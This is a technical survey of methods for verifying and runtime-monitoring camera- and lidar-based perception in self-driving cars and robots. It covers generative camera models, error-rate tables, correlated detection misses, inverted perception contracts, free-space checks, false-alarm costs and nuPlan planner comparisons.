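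A proof that uses a geometric model of the camera covers every position in the stated range, including positions where nobody has taken a photograph. However, it applies only to scenes whose shapes and colours engineers have specified, and wet asphalt at dusk would be hard to specify. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* that researchers have built such models for road-following cameras, aircraft landing cameras and the lidar of a racing car, but that the approach is hard to extend to visually complex scenes.

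### A camera that is a neural network

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) trained a network to produce the images instead. Their test case was a light aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. A camera on the wing sends images to a perception network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline. A simple formula then converts these estimates into a steering angle.

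They collected 10,000 runway images from a flight simulator and used them to train a generative adversarial network, a pair of networks trained against each other, in which one produces images and the other classifies images as real or generated. The trained generator produces an image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two extra numbers. The extra numbers account for differences between images taken at the same position and heading, such as whether a centreline dash is in view.

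Joining the generator to the perception network gives a single network with four inputs instead of one per pixel, small enough for existing verification tools. Katz and colleagues divided the aircraft's positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated the possible steering angles in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for cells near the runway's edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn.

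The calculation needed drastic simplifications. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the original images were in colour and measured 200 by 360 pixels, but the verified system used greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels. The researchers also replaced their first generator with a smaller network that imitated it.

The proof covers every image that the generator can produce and no others. To find out how much that leaves out, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. For the generator they used, even the worst match differed only by a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. Another generator, trained in a different way, seemed to produce only stretches of runway between the centreline dashes, so a proof using it would have covered a runway with no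 dashes.

This check is worth copying, but it compares the generator only with its own training images. Those images came from one 200-metre stretch of one simulated runway, so the check doesn't cover skid marks or rain.

### A camera replaced by a table

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, left images out of the model altogether. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network for the same taxiing task, and replaced both the camera and the network with a table of how often each true state leads to each estimate. The table for heading came from 11,108 labelled images:

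| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centreline. Combining the tables with a simplified controller and simplified aircraft motion gives a Markov chain, a model in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. The program PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all the paths that lead to a failure.

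One such path begins with the aircraft on the centreline and heading straight. TaxiNet wrongly estimates that it is heading left, so the controller turns it right. The aircraft is now heading right, but TaxiNet again estimates left, and the controller turns it further right, taking the heading past the permitted 35 degrees. In the published model, the chance of exceeding the limit within the first two decisions works out at about 1 per cent.

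The table's size depends on the number of possible outputs, not the size of the network, so the method works for networks far too large for reachability analysis. PRISM took less than a tenth of a second to analyse 30 steps. However, the result is only a probability, and its accuracy depends on the table's accuracy. Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent samples and that conditions in use match those in the data.

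The zero in the table is also doubtful. TaxiNet never classified left as right in 2,101 images, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 0.14 per cent. The researchers calculated confidence intervals for the final probability, but they ignored transitions that never occurred in the data, and the calculation got no further than four steps in two hours.

| Camera model | What the proof covers | What can make it wrong |
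|---|---|---|
| Geometric formula | All positions in the stated range, for the scene described | Anything missing from the description, such as glare |
| Learned generator | All images that the generator can produce | Real images that it cannot produce |
| Table of error rates | The chance of a crash if errors occur at the stated rates | Too little data, new conditions or linked errors |

### An emergency-braking system, step by step

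Cleaveland and colleagues extended the table method to account for limited data and applied it to a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Their controller brakes lightly or fully depending on the time to collision and the distance needed to stop. It does not brake in frames where the detector misses the obstacle. To meet the requirement, the car must never come within five metres of the obstacle.

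The method has five steps. The figures for the example bin are invented, to show the arithmetic:

1. **Divide the distance into bins.** Suppose one bin runs from 40 to 45 metres and contains 1,000 recorded frames, with the obstacle detected in 700 of them.
2. **Put a confidence interval on each detection rate.** The measured rate is 70 per cent, but the true average could be somewhat higher or lower. For 95 per cent confidence in 40 bins at once, each bin needs 99.875 per cent. The interval is then about 65 to 75 per cent.
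3. **Widen the interval for change within the bin.** The detector may do better at 40 metres than at 45. The researchers fit a smooth curve, called a logistic regression, to all the data and measure how much it changes across each bin. If it falls from 73 to 67 per cent, they add six percentage points at both ends, giving 59 to 81 per cent.
4. **Combine the intervals with the car's motion.** The model also divides distance and speed into boxes. A car in one box may move into any of several others, and the model keeps all of these possibilities open.
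5. **Run the model checker.** PRISM finds the lowest and highest probability of staying safe that any combination of these possibilities and detection rates allows.

Narrower bins contain fewer frames, which makes the intervals in the second step wider, but wider bins need more widening in the third step.

Cleaveland and colleagues prove that, at the chosen confidence level, the true probability of staying safe lies between PRISM's two values. The proof assumes that the true detection rate changes no more within a bin than the fitted curve does. They do not prove this assumption, but they report that it largely held in their case studies and leave the theory for future work.

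### The test in simulation

They tested the method in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle and YOLO11, a widely used object detector. To measure the detection rates, they drove towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 m/s, starting about 210 metres away, which produced 181,000 data points. They then ran the complete braking system 500 times, starting 50 metres away at 20 m/s. The car crashed in 330 runs (66 per cent), so the true crash rate probably lies between 62 and 70 per cent.

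The method's interval contained the true rate at every bin width tested. A version with confidence intervals but no widening contained it only when the bins were narrow. An earlier method, which used the measured rates without confidence intervals, gave definite-looking results that never contained the true rate.

This is good evidence that both corrections are necessary, but weaker evidence that the method would work for a roadworthy car. The test involved one parked car in one simulator, and large bins make the interval very wide, so it can more easily contain the right answer.

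The detection data also came from a car moving at 6 m/s, while the braking runs began at more than three times that speed. In the model, detection depends only on distance. On a real car, hard braking tips the camera downwards and speed can blur the image, so a builder should collect data at the speeds and decelerations the system will meet.

The confidence intervals also treat neighbouring frames as independent. Each run contributed about nine neighbouring frames to a five-metre bin. If these nearly always agree, the bin contains about 500 independent samples rather than 4,300, and the interval should be almost three times as wide.

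### Misses that come in a row

The same assumption is built into the model of the drive. At a given distance, the chance of a detection in the model doesn't depend on what happened in the previous frame, whereas real misses tend to persist from one frame to the next.

If the detector misses each frame with probability 0.3 and the misses are independent, the chance of missing three frames in a row is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027. If they are fully linked, so that one miss guarantees the next two, it is 0.3, about eleven times higher. Between these extremes, let m be the overall miss rate and q the chance that another miss follows a miss:

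> chance of missing n given frames in a row = m × qⁿ⁻¹

Longer runs make a much greater difference. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a system whose tracker drops a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, after which five more lead to a crash. A crash therefore takes 14 consecutive misses:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | 3 in a row | 14 in a row |
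|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (independent) | 0.027 | 0.00000005 |
| 0.6 | 0.108 | 0.0004 |
| 0.9 | 0.243 | 0.076 |
| 1 (fully linked) | 0.3 | 0.3 |

All four detectors miss 30 per cent of frames, but one produces the fatal run about once in 20 million attempts and another about once in 13 attempts.

*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this with simulated drives, in which the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions far more than the overall detection rate did. A car could avoid a collision even with a low detection rate if the gaps were short enough.

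The intervals of Cleaveland and colleagues do not solve this problem. They let the detection rate vary between, say, 59 and 81 per cent, but misses remain independent even at the lowest rate. The CARLA test was also unlikely to reveal the problem, because the typical run ended in a crash. Linked misses matter most for a car that nearly always stops in time, because only an unusually bad sequence of frames can make it crash.

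Some of the correlation between successive misses comes from pooling data from different conditions. Suppose a detector misses 10 per cent of frames in clear weather and 50 per cent in low sun, and half the drives take place in each. Even if misses are independent within each condition, the chance of three in a row is 0.063, more than twice the 0.027 calculated from the average miss rate of 30 per cent. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environmental condition, which removes the error caused by pooling. *The missing link* goes further and requires a safety case to state, for each condition, how the rate of single-frame errors limits the rate of hazardous sequences.

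A builder can use recordings of whole drives to measure how often one missed detection is followed by another at each distance. If that rate is well above the overall miss rate, the model needs to record whether perception missed the object in the previous frame, and perhaps in several frames before it. Each extra frame of memory doubles the number of perception states, but omitting this memory can make the calculated risk too low by many orders of magnitude.

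### Joining the proof to new data

Perception error rates measured in one place may be wrong for another, and *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* includes a validation step meant to detect this. The first steps are similar to those of Cleaveland and colleagues. Engineers put intervals on the error rates and calculate a minimum probability of safety. They then collect new data where the system will operate and calculate the probability that the error rates there lie within the original intervals.

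For each box of states, the Bayesian calculation starts by treating all possible error rates as equally likely, then updates their probabilities using the new counts. A program draws many sets of rates from the updated distribution and counts how many fit the intervals. The result includes two probabilities, for example 70 per cent confidence that the system is safe at least 99 per cent of the time.

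Wider intervals are more likely to contain the new error rates, but they lower the proved probability of safety. A perception contract involves a similar trade-off.

In a simulated navigation task, four data sets from the original environment scored between 65 and 78 per cent on this measure of fit. Ten environments with biased position estimates all scored zero, and the system's success rate in them fell from 100 per cent to between 3 and 51 per cent. The researchers excluded smaller shifts, which are the harder cases, because they could not firmly classify them. A car is likely to meet many small shifts, such as those caused by a slightly dirty lens.

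The overall score is the median over all the boxes of states. The researchers chose it over the minimum because a few boxes with little data can make the minimum meaninglessly low. But half of the boxes can score below the median, and for a braking car these might include the ones covering the last 20 metres before the obstacle. A builder should check the states close to a crash separately.

In the navigation task, halving the width of the boxes raised the proved minimum probability of safety from 3.6 per cent to 99.98 per cent. A low figure from such a method may therefore reflect a coarse model rather than a dangerous system.

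### Larger driving systems in 2026

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, returned to image generators and applied them to emergency braking. They divided the combinations of the car's speed, up to 30 m/s, and its distance to a stationary obstacle, up to 60 metres, into 10,000 boxes. On the greyscale version of the task, the best earlier method had left 38 per cent of the boxes undecided. Their procedure proved 6,536 boxes safe and found a crash from each of the other 3,464. It took 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

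The colour version uses a new generator whose only extra input is the height of the sun, so it is clear which conditions a proof covers, unlike with the unlabelled numbers in the taxiing study. The new generator also matched unseen simulator images better than an older one with about 130 times as many parameters. After 550 hours, the procedure had decided 82 per cent of the boxes.

The car in this benchmark slows at 2.5 m/s² with the brakes off and at 7.9 m/s² with full braking. It would therefore stop in time without braking from nearly two-fifths of the starting states, and could not stop in time even with full braking from nearly a third. Perception can affect the outcome only in the remaining three-tenths. The undecided 18 per cent probably lies almost entirely in that region and makes up more than half of it.

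The method avoids the problem of linked misses because its proofs let the sun's height change freely at every step. They therefore cover the worst possible sequence of images, including one in which the detector is wrong on every frame. The real sun moves gradually, so this requirement is stricter than real conditions and makes safety harder to prove.

The images are still only 32 by 32 pixels, and Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the generator to a real camera. For the colour version, they had to replace the benchmark's original perception network with a simpler kind. In a comparison with a ten-hour limit, the procedure proved 120 boxes safe with the simpler network and 10 with a network of the original type and size. This larger network was harder to verify, but its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate.

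In *Testing Between the Test Cases*, Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) examined small end-to-end models that turn a camera image into a steering angle. At each of many points along two roads in the CARLA simulator, they took one image in clear weather and one in fog, at night or in low sun. They calculated how far the steering could shift for any blend of the two images. At 20 miles per hour, a shift of 0.84 degrees lasting 1.85 seconds would carry the car out of its lane. They accepted a model if its average shift over the route could never exceed 0.84 degrees.

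On the highway, every result of the calculation matched the simulated drives. On the other road, a city arterial, the calculation rejected two combinations of model and weather that had completed their laps in the simulator. The calculation included cases where the fog or darkness changed strength from one point to the next, while in each simulated lap the strength stayed constant.

In full fog on the arterial road, a model trained only in clear weather had an average shift of 69 per cent of the limit, but at 41 per cent fog the average reached 101 per cent. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test conditions, and use this to explain why the car left its lane on every foggy lap.

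The explanation does not fit, because the car drove those laps in full fog, where the average shift was within the limit. The averaging is a likelier cause, because a left shift at one bend and a right shift at another cancel out over a lap, although either can take the car out of its lane. The calculation also does not follow the car as it drifts and starts to see different images, so it is an open-loop bound plus an estimate of the closed-loop effect. A builder who uses this method should average over a couple of seconds at a time, not over the whole route.

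## Acting safely when perception may be wrong

Tests can show how often a car's perception fails, but during a drive the safety layer cannot compare the perceived scene with the true one, so it has to allow for errors it cannot measure. It can keep larger distances, act on the most dangerous scene that fits perception's output, look for signs that perception has failed, or check the road with a simpler method. All four slow the car or make it brake more often than necessary.

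### Wider margins

Suppose perception can misjudge the front car's speed by up to 2 m/s and overstate the gap by up to 10 per cent. In the worked example, both cars travel at 25 m/s and the safe distance is 58.2 metres. If the front car is actually travelling at 23 m/s, it can stop in less space, so the safe distance rises to 64.2 metres. Perception could measure a gap of that size as 70.6 metres, so the checker has to require a measured gap of at least 70.6 metres. At 25 m/s, the rear car covers that distance in 2.8 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for the original 58.2 metres.

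If every car kept the extra 12.4 metres, a lane would carry about 1,200 cars an hour instead of 1,435, assuming each car is 4.5 metres long. Other drivers are also more likely to move into a longer gap, and the car behind then has to drop back again.

A fixed margin has to cover the worst perception error in any conditions. If perception estimates its own uncertainty, the car can often use a smaller margin. *PURSS*, a 2020 paper by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, describes a version of RSS based on this idea. Perception outputs a range of possible scenes that contains the true one with a chosen probability. For a pedestrian who seems to be walking at 0.1 m/s, the range might also include a scene where the pedestrian is standing still. The car may do only what RSS would permit in every scene in the range.

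In one of their examples, perception measures the front car's speed as 30 m/s, with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If the rear car is also travelling at 30 m/s and the other parameters are those of the worked example, the safe distance grows with the chosen confidence:

| Confidence | Lowest speed assumed for the front car | Safe distance |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement taken as exact | 30 m/s | 79.1 m |
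| 68 per cent | 29 m/s | 82.8 m |
| 95 per cent | 28 m/s | 86.4 m |

According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), the chosen confidence is a lower bound on the probability that a permitted action is safe. The action is safe if the true scene is in the range, and it may still be safe if the scene is outside it.

This requires calibrated estimates, meaning that 95 per cent ranges contain the true value 95 per cent of the time. The confidence must also apply to the whole scene. If perception gives each of twenty vehicles its own 95 per cent range and the errors are independent, all twenty ranges will be right only 36 per cent of the time.

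Bernhard, Hart and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty*, start from an acceptable risk and widen the RSS distances until the probability that the distances are too short falls below that risk. In simulated motorway merging, the researchers could trade safety against progress by changing the acceptable risk. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (2026) applies a similar idea to planning. It enlarges each detected obstacle until the outline covers the position error with the chosen probability.

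Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Perceptual Risk-Aware Adaptive Responsibility Sensitive Safety for Autonomous Driving*, train a model to rate how risky each scene is for perception and choose the RSS parameters accordingly. They report smaller margins and denser traffic within the same risk limits. But a second learned model then determines how cautious the rules are. If that model underestimates the risk, the car shortens its margins when it needs longer ones.

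*Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) includes the uncertainty of the estimate when calculating which states are safe. In simulation, its safety filter nearly eliminated the collisions that occurred with a filter that treated the estimates as exact. It was also less cautious than equally safe fixed margins.

### Why margins do not help with missed objects

All of these methods adjust only for objects that perception has detected. If perception misses a van, the checker has no distance to adjust, so larger margins would not account for the van.

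*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes this objection to safety layers that allow only for errors in position and speed. It also reviews four fatal crashes of cars under automated control with public investigation reports. In three, the system had not detected a truck, a trailer or a crash barrier in its path. In the fourth, it kept reclassifying a pedestrian and ended up ignoring her.

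The risk formula in *Motion Planning for Connected Automated Vehicles at Occluded Intersections With Infrastructure Sensors* (2021) adds the probability that perception is unreliable to the risk of the planned path. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, the calculated risk cannot fall below 1 in 10,000, however much room the planner leaves.

Looking for longer can make a robot less likely to miss a hazard. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026), a robot gathers more observations before it moves, which increases its expected distance from the nearest undetected hazard. A car can similarly gather more observations by slowing down. If it records ten frames a second, it gets one frame every 2.5 metres when driving at 25 m/s and one every half metre at 5 m/s. The extra frames help much less if misses tend to continue over many consecutive frames.

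### Acting on the worst plausible scene

A perception contract gives the permitted outputs for each true state. On the road, the car has the output and needs the true state, so Miao and colleagues invert the contract:

> M⁻¹(y) = all states x for which y is in M(x)

If perception reports a gap of 40 metres and its error is at most 10 per cent of the true gap, the true gap is between 36.4 and 44.4 metres. The method picks the riskiest possible state, here a gap of 36.4 metres, and passes it to the ordinary controller as if perception had reported it.

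This is provably safe if perception conforms to the contract, because the set then contains the true state. The controller's command keeps the riskiest state in the set safe. By the definition of risk, a command that keeps one state safe also keeps every less risky state safe, including the true one.

Miao and colleagues learned the inverted contract from 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, collected in three hours of simulated driving. They tested it in 54 cruise-control scenarios that combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 drives were safe with perfect perception, but with the real detectors only the nine in clear weather were. The other 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane.

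The 33 drives that the inverted contract made safe took on average 2.8 per cent longer than drives with perfect perception. The paper appeared on arXiv in September 2026, but a copy was online by 2024, and the object detector dates from 2023.

In the 12 remaining scenarios, the true state was sometimes outside the inverted contract. This probably contributed to the failures, but the controller mattered too. Nine of the failures occurred with one steering controller, three with another and none with the third, although all three used the same perception and contract. The contract contained the true state in only 91.2 per cent of the test data, so it probably excluded the true state at times during the successful drives too. This does no harm if the contract still contains a state at least as risky as the true one and the same command suits both.

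The riskiest plausible state is clear for the distance to a car ahead, but not always for a position in a lane. In the earlier lane-keeping example, the controller corrects 30 per cent of the offset and the car must stay within 50 cm of the centre. Suppose the car is 40 cm to the right, but perception is so uncertain that 50 cm to the left is also plausible. The left position is riskier because it is farther from the centre, so the controller acts on it and moves the car 15 cm to the right. This puts the car 55 cm from the centre, outside the limit. A builder can avoid this by checking each command against every plausible state.

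In *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023) tried an inverted contract on a real quadcopter. Their network takes a camera-based estimate of a landing pad's position and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalizes large ellipsoids, because one that filled the room would always contain the pad's position but be useless for landing.

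On test data, the true position fell outside the ellipsoid less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The quadcopter landed safely with this method but not without it. Still, at the camera's 60 images a second, an error rate of 0.2 per cent would mean about one error every eight seconds.

In principle, an inverted contract could also cover missed objects. When a detector reports an empty road, the plausible scenes include those with objects it could have missed. If the detector never misses a car within 60 metres, the riskiest plausible scene has a stopped car just beyond that distance. To stop in time, a self-driving car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² can drive at no more than 20 m/s (72 km/h). But nobody can prove that a neural network never misses a car within 60 metres.

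### Detecting a perception failure

A perception monitor looks for signs that the perceived scene is wrong. Many monitors compare sources, because if the radar reports an obstacle and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong. A car that vanishes from an open road between two frames also suggests an error. *Handling residual risk in traffic situations with occluded road users* (Gassmann, 2022) describes a safety layer that combines an RSS check on the plan with lightweight sensor checks on the scene that RSS receives.

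Other monitors measure how far the sensor data differ from the training data, so they might raise an alarm for an overturned lorry. However, a network can detect an unfamiliar object correctly, and it can miss an ordinary pedestrian at night.

A car that stopped at every sign of failure would hardly be usable. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore estimate whether a failure matters for the car's planned path:

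1. A monitor detects a failure and identifies its likely cause.
2. A program builds an alternative scene, for example by adding a vehicle that only the radar detected.
3. A prediction network generates 1,000 possible futures for each of the two scenes, and a formula scores how dangerous each one is for the planned path.
4. The system raises an alarm if the alternative scene is probably much more dangerous than the perceived one.

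The measure behind the last step is a conditional probability:

> relative risk = P(danger in the alternative scene > θ, given danger in the perceived scene ≤ θ)

The threshold θ is a high percentile of the danger scores in the perceived scene, so it adapts to the traffic. If a correctly perceived car cuts in while perception underestimates a distant cyclist's speed, the situation is dangerous, but the perception error adds little to the danger and causes no alarm.

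Antonante and colleagues tested the method on 100 simulated drives with deliberate perception failures, 24 of which ended in a collision. They compared it with a worst-case method that assumes everyone on the road is trying to collide. The counts below follow from their published rates:

| Method | Collisions preceded by an alarm | False alarms in the other 76 drives |
|---|---|---|
| Task-aware, 99th percentile | 22 of 24 | 5 |
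| Task-aware, 95th percentile | 23 of 24 | 11 |
| Worst case | 23 of 24 | 71 |

At the 99th percentile, the first alarm came 4.7 seconds before the collision on average, but the median was only 3.0 seconds. A car travelling at 25 m/s with three seconds' warning of a stationary obstacle has to brake at slightly more than 4 m/s² to stop in time.

The method also has a statistical guarantee, but it does not cover the best result. With 1,000 samples, the formula allows for a sampling error of 3.9 percentage points. Adding this to the 99th percentile takes the total above 100 per cent, so the formula gives no useful bound. A guarantee at that setting would need about 15,000 samples. At the 95th percentile, 1,000 samples are enough, but false alarms more than double.

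The experiment tested only the risk estimate. The researchers built the alternative scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene, which in effect assumes that the first two steps had worked. If the camera and the radar both missed a pedestrian, a real system might have no reason to put that pedestrian in an alternative scene. Every drive contained a perception failure, so the results do not give a false-alarm rate for ordinary driving.

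*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) does include normal driving in its tests. Its monitor caught 29 of 31 perception failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios. With so few trials, the true miss rate could be as high as about one in five, and the paper gives an upper limit of 3.6 per cent for the false-alarm rate. At that limit, a car that went through 100 such scenarios a day would brake needlessly three or four times.

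### Checking for free space

Synergistic Simplex builds on Perception Simplex, which runs a lidar algorithm called Depth Clustering alongside the neural networks. The algorithm calculates the slope from one point to the next in each vertical column of lidar points. A road is nearly level, so a sudden change in slope of more than 10 degrees indicates an obstacle. If the neural networks have not detected that obstacle and the car could hit it, the safety layer brakes.

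Because the algorithm is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could calculate the distance within which it is certain to detect an obstacle of a given height. This is the distance that nobody can prove for a neural network, and it determines a maximum safe speed:

> v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the delay before it brakes, and D is the guaranteed detection distance minus a small margin. For the simulated car, which brakes at 7.5 m/s² after a delay of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 m/s (64 km/h) for obstacles at least 75 cm high. This corresponds to a detection distance of only 21 metres, although the lidar has a range of 100 metres. Farther away, too few beams may hit the obstacle to guarantee detection.

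The assumed delay is too short, since the safety layer's worst-case computing times add up to 0.048 seconds. Correcting it lowers the limit only to 17.4 m/s. Gentler braking, at 4 m/s², lowers the limit much more, to about 13 m/s (47 km/h). By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. Even with full braking, the simulated car would be limited to about 44 km/h in haze and 13 km/h in dense fog.

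Bansal and colleagues ran 2,400 simulations with a stopped vehicle in the car's path. In some, they left the vehicle out of the safety layer's copy of the main system's detections. When the car started below the speed limit, it did as well in these runs as a car that braked from the start.

The researchers also tested the algorithm on real lidar data from 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses among 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to the algorithm splitting one vehicle into two boxes, which left no real misses. But with only 16 scenes tested, up to about 17 per cent of similar scenes could still contain a miss.

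The proof covers obstacles that are stationary or moving away, not ones that cross the car's path. It also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. Later steps, which filter out noise and draw boundaries around objects, could in principle remove a real obstacle.

*Certified Control* requires the main controller to supply the evidence that the road is clear, in the form of selected lidar points. The sensor digitally signs these points so that the controller cannot invent them. The monitor checks that every point lies beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points extend across the whole lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. Each beam must have travelled through empty air to reach its point, so no obstacle both wider and taller than the gaps can be within the stopping distance.

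This approach helps in snow. The controller can use complicated software to discard reflections from snowflakes, and the monitor doesn't have to rely on that software being correct. If the controller wrongly discards reflections from a fallen branch, the evidence has a gap, so the monitor rejects it. The researchers demonstrated both cases on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches.

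The monitor has 32 lines of code. The controller has 2,162, but 2,064 of those belong to two general-purpose libraries, which makes the difference less impressive.

*Certified Control* argues that a monitor with its own simple perception cannot simultaneously be easy to verify, avoid needless interventions and prevent crashes in a wide range of conditions. Perception Simplex fits this argument, since it achieves its guarantee by limiting the car's speed and the weather it can drive in. But the certificate method can also intervene needlessly, braking on a clear road if a software fault prevents the controller from assembling good evidence.

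Other sensors may offer independent checks. Ancha and colleagues (2021) use light curtains, which detect objects along a chosen surface in front of the car. By placing the curtains at random, they can guarantee a minimum probability of detecting an obstacle, even one of an unknown kind.

### What geometry leaves out

A check based only on shape cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It doesn't read traffic lights, indicators or a police officer's hand signals, and it can't predict whether a person at the kerb is about to cross. It also doesn't provide the information that the RSS rules need about who has priority at a junction.

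The safety layer also does not check how the planner responds to an obstacle that perception has detected. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer jumping in front of the car. If the main system misses the deer, the safety layer brakes. Once the main system detects the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer, because swerving might cause a worse crash with another vehicle. A builder therefore needs an RSS check for known obstacles as well as a free-space check for missed ones.

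### When stopping is dangerous

Suppose a car travelling at 25 m/s brakes at 8 m/s² for an obstacle that isn't there. The driver 20 metres behind, travelling at the same speed, takes one second to react and then brakes equally hard. The second car hits the first three seconds after the first began braking, at a relative speed of 29 km/h. If the first car had braked at 4 m/s² and the driver behind had still braked at 8 m/s², the gap would never have fallen below 16 metres.

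A safety layer can brake gently on weak evidence of an obstacle and harder as the evidence grows. If the obstacle is real, the gentle start lengthens the stopping distance. For a car travelling at 25 m/s, braking at 4 m/s² for one second and then at 8 m/s² adds 11.5 metres compared with braking at 8 m/s² from the start.

*RESCUE* (2026) calculates the false-alarm rate above which stopping and resetting a robot at every alarm does more harm than good. For two robot-control models, the break-even rates were 1.0 and 0.45 per cent. The monitor that raises the alarms had actual false-alarm rates of about 7 per cent, even though the researchers had tuned it for 5 per cent.

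Similar arithmetic applies to cars. The earlier budget allowed one severe miss every 20,000 hours, with one in five leading to a severe crash. A monitor that catches every severe miss but also stops the car needlessly once every 100 hours causes 200 needless stops for every useful one. If more than one in a thousand of those needless stops leads to a severe crash, the monitor causes more severe crashes than it prevents.

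Handing control to a person is an unreliable alternative, because people who supervise a machine for long periods stop paying close attention. An automatic fallback can also fail after a correct alarm. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 unsuccessful simulated drives. In all of them, the system activated its fallback, but this did not get the drive back on course. Dense traffic was one of the reasons.

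Stopping in the lane takes little perception but leaves the car in the path of traffic. Pulling onto the hard shoulder is usually safer, but the car has to find the shoulder and check that it is empty, possibly with the same perception system that has just failed. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes switching to a separate perception system that doesn't use AI, so that emergency braking is not the only option.

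## Comparing rule-based and learned planners on true and perceived scenes

A self-driving car can crash because its perception system got the scene wrong, or because its planner chose badly even though the perceived scene was accurate. Safety rules can stop a bad plan, but they cannot react to a danger that is missing from the perceived scene. To tell these causes apart, researchers can rerun the same scenario in a simulator with a different planner or perceived scene, which is impossible with a crash on a real road.

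### How PDM-Closed chooses a path

Many of these comparisons include PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula from 2000 for following another car:

> acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its target speed, s the gap to the vehicle in front, and s* the gap the car should keep. The constant a limits the acceleration, and δ sets how early the car eases off as it nears v₀. On an empty road, the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. If the gap is only half of s*, the last term is 4, so the car brakes at 3a or harder.

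No single target speed suits every situation, so PDM-Closed tries several:

1. **Find the route.** A search through the map picks the lanes to follow and their centre line.
2. **Forecast.** The planner assumes that all other road users keep their current speed and direction for eight seconds.
3. **Propose.** It runs IDM with five target speeds, from 20 to 100 per cent of the speed limit, along the centre line and along lines one metre to each side. This gives 15 proposals, each four seconds long.
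4. **Simulate.** A model of the car's controls and motion calculates where each proposal would actually take the car.
5. **Score and choose.** Rules score each result for collisions, traffic law, progress and comfort, and the planner takes the best. If even that one would lead to a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop.

The scoring closely follows that of nuPlan, the benchmark on which Dauner and colleagues tested the planner. In nuPlan, an at-fault collision with another vehicle usually reduces the whole score to zero. Otherwise, the score is a weighted average of time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), keeping to the speed limit (4) and comfort (2).

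Suppose the limit is 50 km/h and another car is crossing ahead. The proposals at 40 and 50 km/h would hit it, so they score 0. The 30 km/h proposal passes behind the car, makes 60 per cent of the expected progress and fully meets the other criteria, so it scores (5 + 3 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.875. The 20 km/h proposal makes 40 per cent of the progress and scores 0.81. The planner therefore chooses 30 km/h, but it would choose 50 km/h if the crossing car were missing from the perceived scene.

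### The 2023 result

Each nuPlan scenario starts from a recorded moment of real traffic and runs for 15 seconds with the planner in control. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. Dauner and colleagues compared planners on 1,118 scenarios, with scores out of 100:

| Planner | Type | Reacting traffic | Replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92 | 93 |
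| IDM alone | Rules | 77 | 76 |
| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 73 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 59 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 53 |

Even the formula from 2000 beat the best learned planner. A version of PDM-Closed with a learned component for long-range forecasts also won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

We can learn little about perception from these results, because nuPlan gave every planner a detailed map and object positions that it treated as true. A neural network produced these position labels, as Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards learning-based planning*. The network works offline and can use lidar data from after each moment as well as before it, so it is much more accurate than perception in a moving car. The dataset also leaves out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made the labels worse.

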